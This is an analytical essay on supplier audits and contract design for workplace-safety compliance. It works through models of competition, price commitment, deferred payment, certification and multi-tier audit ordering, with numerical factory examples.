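In Rikhtehgar Berenji's model, a supplier can comply without audits even when it has no competitor, though he credits competition with making suppliers comply. If the buyer has only the low-cost producer, that supplier still complies fully once demand reaches 10, the buyer still doesn't audit, and the supplier still takes the whole profit.

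With the addition of a supplier that has lower compliance costs, some supplier will fill any order of 5 or more units, instead of only orders of 10 or more. The dissertation calls this a new contracting opportunity. It is a benefit, though not to the buyer, which earns nothing in either case.

The buyer would do better if both suppliers complied, because they would then have to compete on price. At a demand of 40, the price would fall to about 6 and the buyer would earn about 160. The cheap complier won't spend 20 on complying for an order it expects to lose. The buyer could cover that 20 and still be 140 ahead, but the model doesn't include this option. At a demand of 20, the subsidy wouldn't help, because the cheap producer would respond by staying out and the cheap complier would still charge 10.

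### The public as auditor

In the model, the public detects every violation, and the violator loses 500. In the earlier condition for deterrence, a × L ≥ k, this amounts to a free audit intensity of 100%, so the buyer's own audits would add nothing. Most of the result depends on this detection by the public.

Real violations can stay hidden until something goes wrong, as the Karachi fire showed. Suppose the public exposes 5% of violations and nothing else in the model changes, so the buyer still knows how much effort each supplier has made. Goods from a known violator are then worth 9.5 to the buyer instead of nothing, because they sell normally 95% of the time.

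If the cheap complier is the only supplier and the buyer wants 40 units, it still complies, since it earns 140 by complying and 115 by violating. If the cheap producer also competes for the order, it can violate, accept a price of about 4.6 and leave the buyer almost 4.9 a unit. The cheap complier makes each unit for 6, so if it complied it could leave the buyer at most 4 and would lose the order. It therefore has no reason to spend 20 on compliance. Both suppliers then violate and compete on price, and the cheap producer wins at about 6.6. It earns 80, compared with the 65 it would have earned by complying.

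In this version, competition leads suppliers to violate terms that a single supplier would have met, and the buyer profits from the violations. The buyer earns 115, but would go back to earning nothing if audits caught every violator and so forced compliance. The first chapter of Palmarozzo's *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (2023), a chapter written with Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, notes that buyers face the same temptation in practice, because they may benefit, at least in the short term, when suppliers work faster and more cheaply by evading safety standards.

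A fairly low chance of exposure is enough to prevent this. With an exposure cost of 500, the cheap producer goes back to complying once the public exposes about 7% of violations. With an exposure cost of 50, the public has to expose about 13%.

Rikhtehgar Berenji's result also depends on an implicit assumption that the buyer can see the supplier's effort. He says that the buyer cannot observe whether a supplier is compliant, yet in his solution the price and the order respond to the supplier's actual effort. A buyer could plausibly see that a supplier has built a new staircase, but is much less likely to see whether the supplier leaves it unlocked at night.

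If effort is hidden, the buyer pays for the effort it expects, and a supplier that violates the terms keeps the full price until the public finds out. Whether the supplier complies then depends on how much exposure would cost it. Suppose exposure is certain again but the cheap producer has only 50 to lose. On an order of 40 units at a price of 10, it earns 190 by violating and 180 by complying, so it violates. The buyer expects this and doesn't order. An audit intensity of just over 5% would make complying the better choice. With an exposure cost of 500 and a 5% chance of exposure, the required intensity is about 16%.

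These are small numbers, but someone has to pay for the audits, and a buyer that hands its whole profit to the supplier won't.

A buyer's distrust can also be self-fulfilling when the buyer can't see a supplier's effort to comply. If the buyer expects the supplier to violate the safety terms and would refuse its goods, the supplier has no reason to comply. When effort is visible, the supplier can avoid this by investing in compliance first.

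Assuming that the buyer's fallback is worthless affects who gets the money more than it affects compliance. Suppose the buyer can get compliant goods elsewhere for 7 a unit. Neither supplier can charge more than 7, so the buyer keeps 3 on every unit. But each supplier now needs an order of at least 20 units to cover its compliance costs, and the buyer fills smaller orders from the fallback. The buyer still has no reason to audit, because its profit doesn't depend on what the suppliers do.

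Another assumption is that suppliers can set the price, which Rikhtehgar Berenji defends with the example of Nike and Adidas. The two brands have a lot of pricing power over their shoe factories, which depend on them, but less over their clothing suppliers, which they share with competitors. Smaller brands may have little pricing power over any supplier. Buyers that do set the price and quantity can use them as incentives by committing to both before the audit.

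### When the price comes first

In the two-supplier model, suppliers pay for compliance before they quote prices, so price competition cannot make them cut that spending. Some buyers work in roughly this order. *Supplier Audit Information Sharing and Responsible Sourcing* gives Walmart as an example of a company that uses audits to rate factories when it awards contracts. But Li & Fung's deadlines for factories with orders in production apply in the opposite situation, where an inspector finds a problem after the factory has agreed on a price.

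The dissertation sets out to analyze audits that come before contracts and audits that come after them, each with one supplier and with two. It solves only the cases in which audits come first, and describes its analysis of the others as "in progress". No published version of the chapter seems to exist. Pacific University's staff profile, *Hossein Rikhtehgar Berenji, PhD*, mentions awards for work on contracting for social and environmental responsibility but no paper on competition between suppliers.

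The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of the missing half. Suppose the cheap producer has won an order for 40 units, and the buyer will cancel it before production starts if an audit finds a violation. Leaving aside exposure by the public, the producer stands to lose its margin on the order, which is the price minus 4 on each of the 40 units. Complying would cost it 60.

| Price per unit | Margin the supplier would lose | Audit intensity needed |
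|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 25% |
| 8 | 160 | 38% |
| 6.5 | 100 | 60% |
| 6 | 80 | 75% |
| 5.5 | 60 | 100% |
| 5 | 40 | No audit is enough |

Without a rival, the cheap producer can charge 10 and the buyer needs an audit intensity of 25%. A rival that is a cheap complier and intends to comply has total costs of 6.5 a unit, so it pushes the price down to about 6.5 and the required intensity up to 60%. If it intends to violate, it can bid 6, which raises the required intensity to 75%. A rival as efficient as the cheap producer could push the price below 5.5. At that price, even certain detection does not deter a violation, because the supplier would rather risk losing the order than pay to comply.

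So competition before signing increases the need to audit, though the buyer's gain from the lower price will often exceed the extra audit cost. Cutting the price from 10 to 6.5 saves the buyer 140 on this order, while raising the audit intensity from 25% to 60% costs less than 2 if each audit costs 5 and always finds violations. A buyer that takes the saving without auditing more ends up with locked exits. The lower price is also a much worse deal when inspectors miss many violations. If they find only 60%, the buyer has to audit every time at a price of 6.5 and cannot reach the required intensity at 6.

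Paying a supplier more than it strictly needs gives it something to lose, much as pay above the going rate (an efficiency wage) does for a worker. Zarei and Rasti-Barzoki (2020), in *A mechanism design approach to a buyer's optimal auditing policy*, apply this idea to a repeated game between a buyer and one critical supplier. More auditing lets the buyer pay a lower price, but the supplier then has less to lose, which may cancel out the improvement in detection.

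Plambeck and Taylor (2015), however, suggest in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* that when suppliers can hide violations from auditors, reducing a supplier's margin might motivate compliance better than more obvious measures.

### Do other models agree?

Models that leave out audits reach mixed conclusions about competition, partly because they define it differently. Karaer and co-authors (2017) study a buyer that sets the price and can help pay for a supplier's environmental improvements. According to Rikhtehgar Berenji's summary, they find that if a buyer with a single supplier should pay a higher price, it should also cover the whole cost of the improvements, and that sharing costs becomes less effective once a rival supplier enters. This is a reason for caution about the subsidy of 20 in the example above, although in the 2017 model only the existing supplier can receive help, and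 the rivals differ only in production cost.

Agrawal and Lee (2019) consider a buyer that can choose between sustainable and conventional sourcing, and whose suppliers have no power over the price. Rikhtehgar Berenji reports their finding that when suppliers compete, the buyer does not benefit from deterring a supplier, presumably from adopting sustainable practices. This is mild evidence in favor of competition, but it concerns a supplier's open decision to adopt a practice, so it is little evidence about violations that a supplier would rather hide.

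The most recent of these models, *Improving a supplier's social responsibility* (Golmohammadi, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), finds that stronger price competition leads firms to invest more in their suppliers and makes those suppliers more responsible. But the competition is between two separate supply chains, each with one firm and one supplier, so no supplier has to underbid another for an order. The firms pay for the improvements themselves, and a third party may reveal to consumers how well each supplier complies, so a firm can compete by having a more responsible supplier. The result therefore doesn't address the worry about margins at a factory that has cut its price to keep an order.

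Golmohammadi and colleagues also find that a firm gains from seeing everything its supplier does only when improvements are cheap for the supplier. This fits the pattern in the table above, since learning about a violation does little good if the price leaves the supplier no money to fix it.

### What happens in factories

Palmarozzo's third chapter comes closest to testing the buyer's threat to leave. She examines how suppliers' economic relationship with the buyer relates to whether they fix the working-condition violations that audits find. Suppliers are more likely to fix violations when the buyer takes a larger share of their output, and also when the buyer has more alternative suppliers.

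Both results are what the deterrence condition predicts, since in both cases the factory has more to fear from a failed audit. But the finding concerns corrective action after an audit, so it supports the idea that competition makes audits more effective, but not the idea that competition can replace them. The finding is also an association, and buyers may have more alternatives in places where factories are better run or repairs are cheaper. Those conditions, rather than buyers' threat to leave, could then explain the corrective action.

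Evidence on how buyers purchase suggests that competition between suppliers does not reduce the need to audit. *Buyer-supplier relationships and organizational values in supplier social compliance* (Jajja, Asif and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier field studies. Among these, Oka (2010) links market-based buying, in which buyers keep their suppliers at arm's length, to more violations. Jiang (2009) finds that short-term, transactional relationships make no difference to compliance, while long-term ones improve it.

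Neither finding isolates the effect of price. Buyers that stay with a factory for years may have picked better factories to begin with, and a factory with steady business can spread the cost of a staircase over more orders. Arm's-length buyers may also audit less. The studies are therefore weak evidence that low prices cause violations, but they give reason to doubt that competition among bidders will produce compliance by itself.

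Although a buyer with many alternative suppliers is the one best placed to buy at arm's length, Palmarozzo's result and Oka's can both hold if having alternatives improves safety but constantly switching between them harms it. A factory has much more reason to repair an unsafe staircase if it expects to keep an order for as long as it passes its audits than if it expects to lose the order next season to a bid two cents lower, however many inspectors the buyer sends.

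## Which contract terms make a supplier comply?

A factory can count on keeping its order after a repair only if the buyer has promised this in advance. Rikhtehgar Berenji, Nagesh Murthy and Zhibin Yang analyse such promises in a chapter about a buyer with a single supplier. The buyer sets the price and quantity, which the supplier can accept or refuse. The buyer can fix the price, the quantity, both or neither before anyone knows the audit result.

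### Fixing the price before the audit

Three costs matter:

- The compliance cost is what the supplier spends before the audit. Suppose full compliance costs 60, so a 70% chance of being compliant costs 42.
- The correction cost is what the supplier spends on repairs after failing the audit. Suppose repairs cost 100 for a factory that did nothing beforehand, and 30 for one that put in 70% of the effort.
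- The audit cost is what the buyer spends. Suppose an audit that is certain to find a violation costs 5, so one with a 60% chance costs 3.

As in the two-supplier example, the buyer wants 40 units, which cost 4 each to make and sell for 10. Repairs make a factory fully compliant. If an audit misses a violation, the public always finds out, and the buyer loses all its sales but still pays for the goods. The buyer pays w per unit for q units, the supplier's compliance effort is e, and audit intensity is a.

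| Outcome | Probability | Buyer's profit before the audit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is compliant | e | (10 − w) × q |
| Audit catches a violation and the supplier corrects it | (1 − e) × a | (10 − w) × q |
| Audit misses a violation and the public exposes it | (1 − e) × (1 − a) | −w × q |

A buyer that has promised nothing will wait for the audit result and then offer the lowest price the factory will accept. If the factory passed, that price is its production cost of 4 a unit. If it failed, the buyer has to add the cost of repairs, because the factory would otherwise refuse to make them. Either way, the factory doesn't recover what it spent on compliance before the audit, so it spends nothing. The buyer always audits, finds the violation, pays 6.5 a unit and earns 135.

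Now let the buyer fix the price at about 5.28 beforehand and pay it whether the factory passes at once or has to make repairs. The factory then bears its own repair bill. Effort before the audit pays off twice, by lowering both the chance of failing and the size of the repairs. When the buyer audits with certainty, the factory's best effort is

effort = 1 − compliance cost / (2 × correction cost)

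which here is 1 − 60/200 = 70%. The factory spends 42 on compliance and 9 on average on repairs, which uses up its margin of 51. The buyer earns 184, or 49 more than without the promise. The goods end up compliant in both cases, because the audit catches everything. But without the promise people always work in an unsafe building until the auditor arrives, and with it they do so 30% of the time.

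If a contract fixes only the quantity, the factory still makes no effort to comply, because the buyer sets the price after the audit and can push it down to the factory's costs.

Fixing the quantity as well as the price can help the buyer, but only if audits are expensive. Suppose certain detection costs 150 instead of 5. A buyer that promised nothing would not order at all, since repairs and auditing would cost 250 and the goods earn only 240. If the buyer fixes the price, it audits at an intensity of 80%, and the factory's effort should be 62.5%. But the factory could instead make an effort of about 19% and, if it fails the audit, walk away from a repair bill of about 80. To make this gamble unattractive, the buyer has to pay 5.44 a unit, which leaves the factory a profit of about 9. In Rikhtehgar Berenji's solution, a buyer that also fixes the quantity doesn't have to worry about the factory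 walking away, so it pays 5.22 a unit and keeps the 9 for itself.

I'd be careful with that last gain because it depends on the supplier being bound to repair and deliver. A buyer's promise to order 40 units doesn't bind the factory unless the contract also makes refusing to repair expensive.

Fixing the price can also make the final goods less safe. At an audit cost of 130, a buyer that promises nothing always audits, corrects every violation and earns 10. If the buyer fixes the price, the factory's effort rises from nothing to 67.5% and the buyer earns about 56. But it audits only 92% of the time, so 2.5% of orders ship with an undetected violation. Rikhtehgar Berenji finds that promises improve overall compliance in most cases, and this is one of the exceptions.

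### When a stricter standard lowers effort

Buyers tend to tighten their codes over time, which raises all three costs. If the buyer always audits, a tighter code increases the supplier's effort only when it raises the correction cost by a larger percentage than the compliance cost. Suppose a new fire code raises the compliance cost by 20%, to 72. If the correction cost rises by only 10%, effort falls from 70% to 67%, because it is now relatively cheaper to leave the work until after the audit. If the correction cost rises by 30%, effort increases to 72%.

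When audits are too expensive for the buyer to be sure of catching violations, a stricter standard always lowers the supplier's compliance effort. As in the inspection game, the buyer audits only if there are enough violations to find. Raising the audit cost from 150 to 165 lowers effort from 62.5% to 59%. The goods that reach customers may still become more compliant if more auditing makes up for the lost effort, which requires a large enough market and a compliance cost that grows faster than the correction cost. A stricter standard also makes some small orders not worth placing.

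Commitment does not help in every contract. Rikhtehgar Berenji cites Kim and Netessine (2013), who studied a buyer and supplier that could work together to lower the uncertain cost of a new component. Neither put any effort into this work if the buyer had already committed to a price, a quantity or both.

### Paying later

A buyer can also make payment depend on what happens after delivery. After lead was found in applesauce, the supply-chain researcher Christopher Tang told ProFood World that manufacturers should pay a premium for good products and perhaps hold back payment for a suspect product until it is safe (*Applesauce contaminated with lead shows need for accountability incentives*).

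Babich and Tang (2012), in *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration*, compare ways of paying a supplier that might secretly use a cheaper or dangerous ingredient. Under deferred payment, the buyer pays after a waiting period, and only if customers have found nothing wrong. Under inspection, the buyer pays at once if the goods pass a test. Deferred payment can deter adulteration completely, but inspection cannot. This may be because, as in the inspection game, a buyer that expects clean goods has little reason to keep testing them, while customers keep using the product however rare adulteration is. Combining both methods does no better than using the better one alone.

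Deferred payment is a strong incentive to comply because it puts the whole price at risk. In the example of a 40-unit order at 6.5 each, compliance costs the factory 60. If the buyer responds to a violation by cancelling before production, the factory loses its margin of 100, so audits need a 60% chance of discovering the violation to make it comply. If the buyer instead withholds payment after the factory has made the goods, the factory loses 260, and a 23% chance is enough.

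The drawback is that someone has to finance the wait. If the supplier borrows at 20% a year and the buyer at 5%, a six-month delay on 260 costs the supplier 26 and saves the buyer 6.5, and the difference will probably end up in the price. Babich and Tang identify four factors that decide between deferral and inspection:

- what an inspection costs relative to its accuracy;
- how much the buyer must pay if adulterated goods reach customers;
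- the gap between the two firms' borrowing rates, relative to how quickly customers discover defects;
- how much the supplier saves by adulterating.

A buyer has more reason to defer payment when the supplier has little to gain from adulteration or the consequences are mild. Lai and Rui (2015) find that deferring all or only part of the payment can be best, depending on how strongly the supplier is tempted to adulterate and how fast information about defects accumulates.

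It is less clear that any of this works for fire exits. Kraft, Valdés and Zheng (2020) point out in *Motivating Supplier Social Responsibility Under Incomplete Visibility* that nobody can learn about working conditions by examining the product. A shirt from a factory with locked exits is as good as any other. If there is a 5% chance that the violation comes to light before the payment is due, the violation costs the factory 13 on average and saves it 60. For safety terms of this kind, audits have to detect the violations that customer complaints would not.

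The buyer can then choose how much to hold back. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) distinguishes paying the full amount at once from paying in instalments (milestone payments). With an audit intensity of 60%, a final instalment of 100 is enough to deter the factory, which can use the other 160 to buy cloth and pay wages. A factory that goes unpaid may stop paying its workers, the people the safety term is meant to protect.

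### Paying more

A price premium gives the supplier more to lose, but extra audits are usually much cheaper, as the two-supplier example showed. A premium makes sense when better audits are unavailable at any price. If the best inspectors catch only 40% of violations, a factory with a compliance cost of 60 complies only if its margin is at least 150, which requires a price of 7.75 per unit on the 40-unit order. According to Rikhtehgar Berenji's summary, Cho and co-authors (2018) also find that pricing and inspection substitute for each other in curbing child labour.

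Kraft and colleagues cite field research in which buyers rarely paid premiums, and the premiums they did pay often failed to improve suppliers' practices. One possible reason for the failures is that a premium is an incentive only if the buyer would withdraw it for noncompliance. If a factory expects to receive 7.75 a unit even with its exits locked, the premium gives it no reason to unlock them.

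### Telling honest suppliers from dishonest ones

These payment terms influence a supplier that has already signed. A buyer also wants to know which suppliers will cut corners whenever it is profitable. A contract can sometimes reveal this hidden information by offering terms that only one kind of supplier wants.

*Sourcing Under Supplier Responsibility Risk* (Chen and Lee, 2017) compares certification, process audits (audits of how a supplier works) and contingent payment when the buyer cannot observe a supplier's "intrinsic ethical level". Audits and contingent payment can each directly lower the risk of violations, but neither alone separates more ethical suppliers from less ethical ones as well as certification does.

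Making a contract less generous can drive away careful suppliers before careless ones. Suppose two factory owners bid for an order that pays 50 after production costs, and keeping the safety terms costs either of them 30. The careful owner always keeps the terms, while the careless owner keeps them only when that is more profitable. The buyer pays a further 20 if it finds no violation, and it has a 10% chance of finding one that occurs. The careful owner earns 50 + 20 − 30 = 40. The careless owner violates the terms and earns 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 68 on average. Because the order is worth more to the careless owner, the buyer can reduce its offer to a level that the careful owner refuses and the careless owner still accepts.

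More audits would not help the buyer tell the careful owner from the careless one either. With enough audits, the careless owner complies too, and both sign the contract. The buyer gets safe factories but doesn't learn which one it could safely audit less.

Certification costs the careless owner more than the careful one. Suppose a factory must have its site in order and pay a fee of 5 to be certified. The careful owner has already done the work and pays only the fee, while the careless owner pays 35 for the work and the fee together. If certified factories earn 20 more on an order, only the careful owner applies. The extra payment has to be between 5 and 35, because below 5 neither owner would apply and above 35 both would.

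NYU Stern's *Ethical Sourcing in Emerging Economies* (2013), the announcement of a talk by Li Chen, describes an earlier version of this research that supports the point about payment. When responsibility problems would be very costly to the buyer, the best scheme for screening suppliers through delayed payment is no better than choosing a supplier at random.

Chen and Lee also find that the three instruments complement one another, and that using them together makes screening more effective and lowers the cost of sourcing. This seems to conflict with Babich and Tang, who find that combining mechanisms adds nothing. The results probably differ because the two papers address different problems. In Babich and Tang, the buyer needs to deter one hidden action, so once one mechanism does that, a second is redundant. In Chen and Lee, the buyer also needs to find out what kind of supplier it is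 dealing with, and audits are still useful after a certified supplier's contract starts.

The example works only if a supplier can't easily get the certificate without doing the work. The Karachi factory got one with falsified documents. *Responsible Sourcing Under Supplier-Auditor Collusion* covers a cruder method, in which an unethical supplier bribes its auditor.

### Auditing before or after the contract

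Auditing a supplier before the contract tests whether it qualifies, while auditing it afterward monitors compliance, and the two suit different safety terms. Suppose a contract is worth 100 a year to a factory. The factory needs a second staircase, which costs 60 once, and must keep its exits unlocked, which costs 10 a year in slower work and stolen stock.

A qualification test works well for the staircase. If inspectors notice a missing staircase 60% of the time, the factory loses 60 on average by not building one, so it is just worth building. Afterwards the factory can't easily remove it. The buyer is also in its strongest position before signing, because it has no shirts in production and can choose another factory.

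An inspection before signing is nearly useless for detecting locked exits, because the factory can unlock them for the visit and lock them again afterwards. Monitoring after signing can catch this, and an audit intensity of 10% is enough to deter the factory from locking the exits. Monitoring works badly for a missing staircase, because by the time an auditor finds the problem, people have already been working on the third floor and the buyer may need the goods.

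A buyer that can afford only one kind of audit should choose it based on how easily a supplier could undo its compliance. Testing before the contract suits new buildings, machines and ventilation systems, which are hard to undo. Monitoring after the contract suits working hours, locked doors and subcontracting, where a supplier can easily go back to its old practices.

Buyers also choose when to consider safety in selecting a supplier. According to *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, they focus on features of the supplier, such as its financial stability, when deciding who qualifies, and consider features of the offer, such as price, only at the final selection. If they score fire exits alongside price at that stage, a low enough bid can make up for a locked exit. Making unlocked exits a condition of qualifying prevents this.

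### The clauses that do the work

A typical contract spreads these mechanisms over five clauses: audit rights, corrective-action deadlines, flow-down, indemnity and termination. Many are badly written. Kraft and colleagues quote a trade association for contract managers as saying that clauses on social responsibility remain "unilaterally imposed, vague and formally hardly enforceable". The UN Global Compact's *Responsible Contracting in Sustainable Procurement* warns that even the kind of clause it recommends does not guarantee compliance with new sustainability regulations.

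**Audit rights** set the upper limit on audit intensity. Like Li & Fung's code, the clause should give full access and in effect treat a refusal of entry as a failed audit. Otherwise a factory with a locked exit would be better off refusing entry. The terms also have to be specific enough for an audit to settle whether the supplier complied. Rikhtehgar Berenji assumes that buyer and supplier can both verify whether the supplier passed. They can do this for a term about whether an exit was locked at a given time, but they could disagree about whether a factory was "reasonably safe".

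**Corrective-action deadlines** should come with a statement of who pays for the repairs, because that affects what the supplier does before the audit. In the commitment example with cheap audits, if the buyer offers to cover 20 of the 100 that full repairs would cost, the supplier's effort falls from 70% to 62.5%, because failing now costs the supplier less. If the buyer instead covers 20 of the 60 that full compliance before the audit would cost, effort rises to 80%. Helping early is clearly the better deal, since either subsidy costs the buyer 1 or less once the fixed price has adjusted.

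Kraft and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, recommending that a buyer invest more in a supplier's capabilities when the available information suggests its practices are poor. Their examples include Starbucks, which has put more than $100 million into farmer loans and similar programmes. Harvard Business School's *Virtue Out of Necessity?* summarises a study by Richard Locke, Matthew Amengual and Akshay Mangla, who suggest that buyers achieve more by solving problems together with suppliers than by threatening to leave. A deadline is still useful in such a relationship because both sides then know when the help has failed.

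Flow-down clauses, which require suppliers to hold their own suppliers to the same terms, weaken with each step down the chain. Suppose 70% of suppliers check their own suppliers as promised, and a check finds 60% of violations. Checks then catch 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of violations one step down the chain, and about 29% at the next step if the firms there are no more diligent. A buyer that cares about a particular subcontractor, such as a dye works, should ask for the right to inspect it directly.

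**Indemnity** obliges the supplier to compensate the buyer for losses that a violation causes. It works without an audit if the violation comes to light, but it is worth no more than the supplier can pay. *Contingent Penalty and Contingent Renewal Supply Contracts in High-Tech Industry* (2021) describes this limit for penalties on running out of stock, where the best lump-sum penalty can be too high for a supplier that is short of money. The supplier must also be willing to sign. *Accountability and Insurance in IoT Supply Chain* (2022), on suppliers of internet-connected devices, requires that the penalty leave the supplier an expected profit of at least zero. A factory that expects a 5% chance of having to pay 80 will want about 4 more for the order. Deferred payment avoids the collection problem because the buyer already holds the money.

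Shifting every loss to the supplier may also be a mistake. The UN Global Compact cites work by the lawyer David Frydlinger and the economist Oliver Hart in favour of contracts in which both sides formally share the risk of failure.

Most of the earlier calculations rely on the **termination** clause, since L is mainly the profit on lost orders. But ending a contract also costs the buyer money, and the threat to leave is hard to believe if leaving would cost the buyer more than the violation does. Suppose the factory charges 6.5 a unit and the only alternative charges 9. Replacing the factory then costs the buyer 100 on an order of 40 units. If staying with a violator costs the buyer 50 on average, it will complain and stay, and a factory that foresees this has no reason to fear the clause. Even if the factory is certain to be caught and thinks there is a 25% chance that the buyer will then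 leave, its expected loss is only 25, a quarter of its margin of 100. That is less than its compliance cost of 60, so it violates the terms.

A buyer can make its threat to leave a violator believable by qualifying a second factory before it needs one. If the second factory would charge 7.5, switching would cost 40, which makes leaving the cheaper choice. The buyer can also rely on penalties that cost it little to carry out, such as withholding the final instalment. But a supplier the buyer can't replace is in a good position to refuse that clause too.

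## In what order, and how often, should suppliers be audited?

When a buyer drops a supplier, it has fewer alternatives left, so its next threat to leave is less believable. A buyer with many suppliers has to consider the order of its audits, because the result of one affects how it can respond to the next.

Zhang (2020), in *Social Responsibility in Supply Networks*, a doctoral thesis at Indiana University, works out the best order for a buyer to audit two tiers of suppliers. Zhang published this part of the thesis in 2022 with Goker Aydin and Rodney Parker. In the model, the buyer purchases from two first-tier suppliers, such as sewing factories A and B, which purchase from second-tier suppliers, such as dye works. An exclusive dye works sells to only one factory, and a shared one sells to both. Every supplier is equally likely to violate the safety terms, and an audit always reveals whether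 it has.

If a supplier fails an audit, the buyer must either pay for corrective action or drop the supplier. Apple, one of Zhang's examples, put suppliers with debt-bonded workers on probation and made them compensate the workers. In 2017 it dropped ten smelters and refiners over minerals that may finance armed conflict.

When a buyer drops a supplier, it also loses that supplier's dependants, the firms that can reach the buyer only through it. If the buyer drops factory A, it loses a dye works that serves only A, and if it drops the only dye works that serves A, it loses A. Having fewer suppliers weakens competition, so the buyer pays a higher price.

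### Drop first, repair later

Zhang proves that a two-stage policy is optimal for the buyer. In the first stage, the buyer audits suppliers and drops any that fail. In the second, it either audits all the remaining suppliers and pays for corrective action where needed, or starts production without further audits.

Repairs should come last. Suppose a buyer plans to audit a dye works and fix whatever it finds, then audit the factory that the dye works depends on and drop the factory if it fails. If the buyer audits the factory first and it fails, the dye works drops out of the supply chain too, and the buyer saves the cost of auditing and repairing it. If neither firm depends on the other, the order makes no difference.

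Once the buyer has finished dropping suppliers, it compares two costs for each unaudited supplier:

- auditing and repairing: audit cost + chance of a violation × repair cost
- leaving it alone: chance of a violation × chance of exposure × penalty

These two costs are the same for every supplier in the model, so the buyer audits either all the remaining suppliers or none. The lower of the two is called the carrying cost of an unaudited supplier.

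The order within the dropping stage is simple if both factories have already passed. The buyer always picks the unaudited dye works whose loss would reduce its profit least, and audits it if

chance of a violation × profit lost by dropping it + audit cost < carrying cost

If even the least valuable dye works fails this test, the buyer stops dropping suppliers.

The least valuable dye works is an exclusive supplier of the factory that has more exclusive suppliers, because that factory already has plenty of competition for its orders. Failed audits therefore shrink the larger group of exclusive suppliers, making the two groups more equal in size. In one of Zhang's examples, factory A has 22 exclusive dye works, factory B has one, and the two factories share another. The buyer starts with the 22. It chooses which dye works to audit by how much profit it would lose without each one, regardless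 of how many of that dye works' neighbours have already passed.

The proof assumes that each dye works is worth more to the buyer when fewer are left. Zhang checked this algebraically for networks with up to 100 dye works. The exception is a network with one dye works behind each factory, where losing either one removes half the network.

### A small network

Zhang also gives figures for a network with four dye works. Two supply only factory A, one supplies only factory B, and one supplies both. Suppose both factories have passed their audits. Zhang's formulas give the buyer's profit before audits and penalties.

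| Dye works the buyer drops | Buyer's profit | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | – |
| One of A's two exclusive ones | 54.4 | 7.3 |
| B's exclusive one | 50.4 | 11.3 |
| The shared one | 49.6 | 12.2 |

Suppose an audit costs 1, corrective action costs 20, and each exposed violation costs the buyer 22. Each dye works has a 50% chance of violating, and the public exposes half of all violations. Leaving a dye works alone then has an average carrying cost of 0.5 × 0.5 × 22 = 5.5, while auditing it and repairing any violation costs 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 on average. The buyer never pays for repairs because leaving the dye works alone is cheaper.

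For one of A's exclusive dye works, the test gives 0.5 × 7.3 + 1 = 4.7, which is below 5.5, so the buyer audits it. If the dye works fails the audit, the buyer drops it. The remaining exclusive dye works are then worth 12.8 each, so the test gives 7.4 and the buyer stops with three dye works unaudited. If it passes, the buyer audits A's other exclusive dye works and then stops whatever the result. The buyer earns 41.0 on average with this plan, compared with 39.8 if it audits nobody.

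So a failure leads this buyer to stop auditing, which Zhang calls "hear no evil, see no evil". A penalty of 42 instead of 22 would keep the buyer auditing through three failures, until only the shared dye works was left. Cheaper repairs would improve safety more than the higher penalty. If corrective action cost 5, auditing and repairing would cost 3.5 per dye works, and the buyer would drop nobody, fix every violation and earn 47.8.

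The main weakness of the model is that suppliers don't choose whether to comply. With a penalty of 22, the buyer never audits the shared dye works. Even if it knew of a violation there, it would keep the dye works, because dropping it would cost 12.2 and keeping it would cost 11 on average. A dye works that understood this would have little reason to keep its exits open. Auditing the least valuable supplier first is a good way to find violations that already exist, but it deters the most valuable suppliers least. A buyer that also wants to deter violations needs to audit those suppliers sometimes, and to back the audits with a penalty it would actually use, such as withholding an instalment.

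### Starting with the first tier

The order is harder to work out when the buyer has not audited the factories either. In another of Zhang's examples, factory A has three exclusive dye works, factory B has one, and they share two. Repairs are too expensive to consider. The best first audit depends on the penalty for an exposed violation:

| Penalty | First audit |
|---|---|
| Below 550 | None |
| 550 to 1,570 | A dye works |
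| 1,570 to 1,704 | Factory B |
| Above 1,704 | Factory A |

When the penalty is very high, the buyer wants to be able to remove a whole side of the network without paying to audit each dye works on it.

At a penalty of 1,500, the buyer first audits a shared dye works, although losing it would cost more than losing an exclusive one. Zhang calls such an audit a "litmus test". If the shared dye works passes, both sides of the network look worth keeping, and the buyer audits A's exclusive dye works next. If it fails, B's side becomes much less attractive, so the buyer audits factory B next. If B also fails, the buyer audits factory A, and a third failure ends the business.

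In the network with four dye works, the expected number of audits tends to rise at first as violations become more likely, then falls. When violations are almost certain and exposure is expensive, the buyer audits the two factories, drops both and is left with no suppliers.

### Suppliers' suppliers

Zhang's buyer audits the dye works itself. It could instead require the factories to do so, as Li & Fung requires its suppliers to assess their own suppliers every year. Zhang cites two studies of this choice, by Huang and co-authors (2017) and Feng and co-authors (2019). Feng and co-authors find that a buyer gains more from dealing directly with upstream suppliers when the network is complex.

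The deterrence condition from the single-supplier case gives a rough idea of when delegation is worthwhile. Suppose a factory uses ten dye works. Compliance costs each of them 30 a year, which they add to their prices. Each would lose 100 if the factory or the buyer caught it violating. Deterring them takes an audit intensity of 30%, or three visits a year in total. If a visit costs the buyer 8, direct auditing costs 24 a year.

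The factory knows the dye works and can visit for 2, so three visits cost it 6. But the factory also pays the higher price for compliant dyeing. Ignoring violations at one dye works saves it 30 on the price and 0.6 on visits. The buyer therefore has to check the factory's work by visiting some dye works itself. How often depends on what the factory would lose if the buyer found a violation there:

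- A large factory that would lose 400 needs an audit intensity of 30.6/400, or about 8%. The buyer's visits cost about 6 a year, and delegation costs 12 in total.
- A small factory that would lose 100 needs an intensity of about 31%. The buyer makes as many visits as before, and delegation costs about 30.

Delegation therefore suits a first-tier supplier that has much more to lose than its own suppliers do. If the factory is small or about to lose the buyer's orders anyway, the buyer should audit the dye works directly.

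Direct audits by the buyer also make more sense when several factories share a supplier. If five factories use the same dye works, each would prefer that another one paid for the visit, while the buyer can cover all five with a single audit. The minerals trade is an extreme case, because a few hundred smelters process ore for manufacturers around the world, so an audit of one smelter covers many supply chains.

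### Fixed or random dates

A buyer audits suppliers to learn which ones violate its terms and to deter violations. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) show in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that these two purposes call for different schedules. They study a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that can learn the firm's quality only through costly inspections. The regulator should inspect at regular intervals if it mainly wants information, and at random, with the same chance at every moment, if it mainly wants to motivate the firm.

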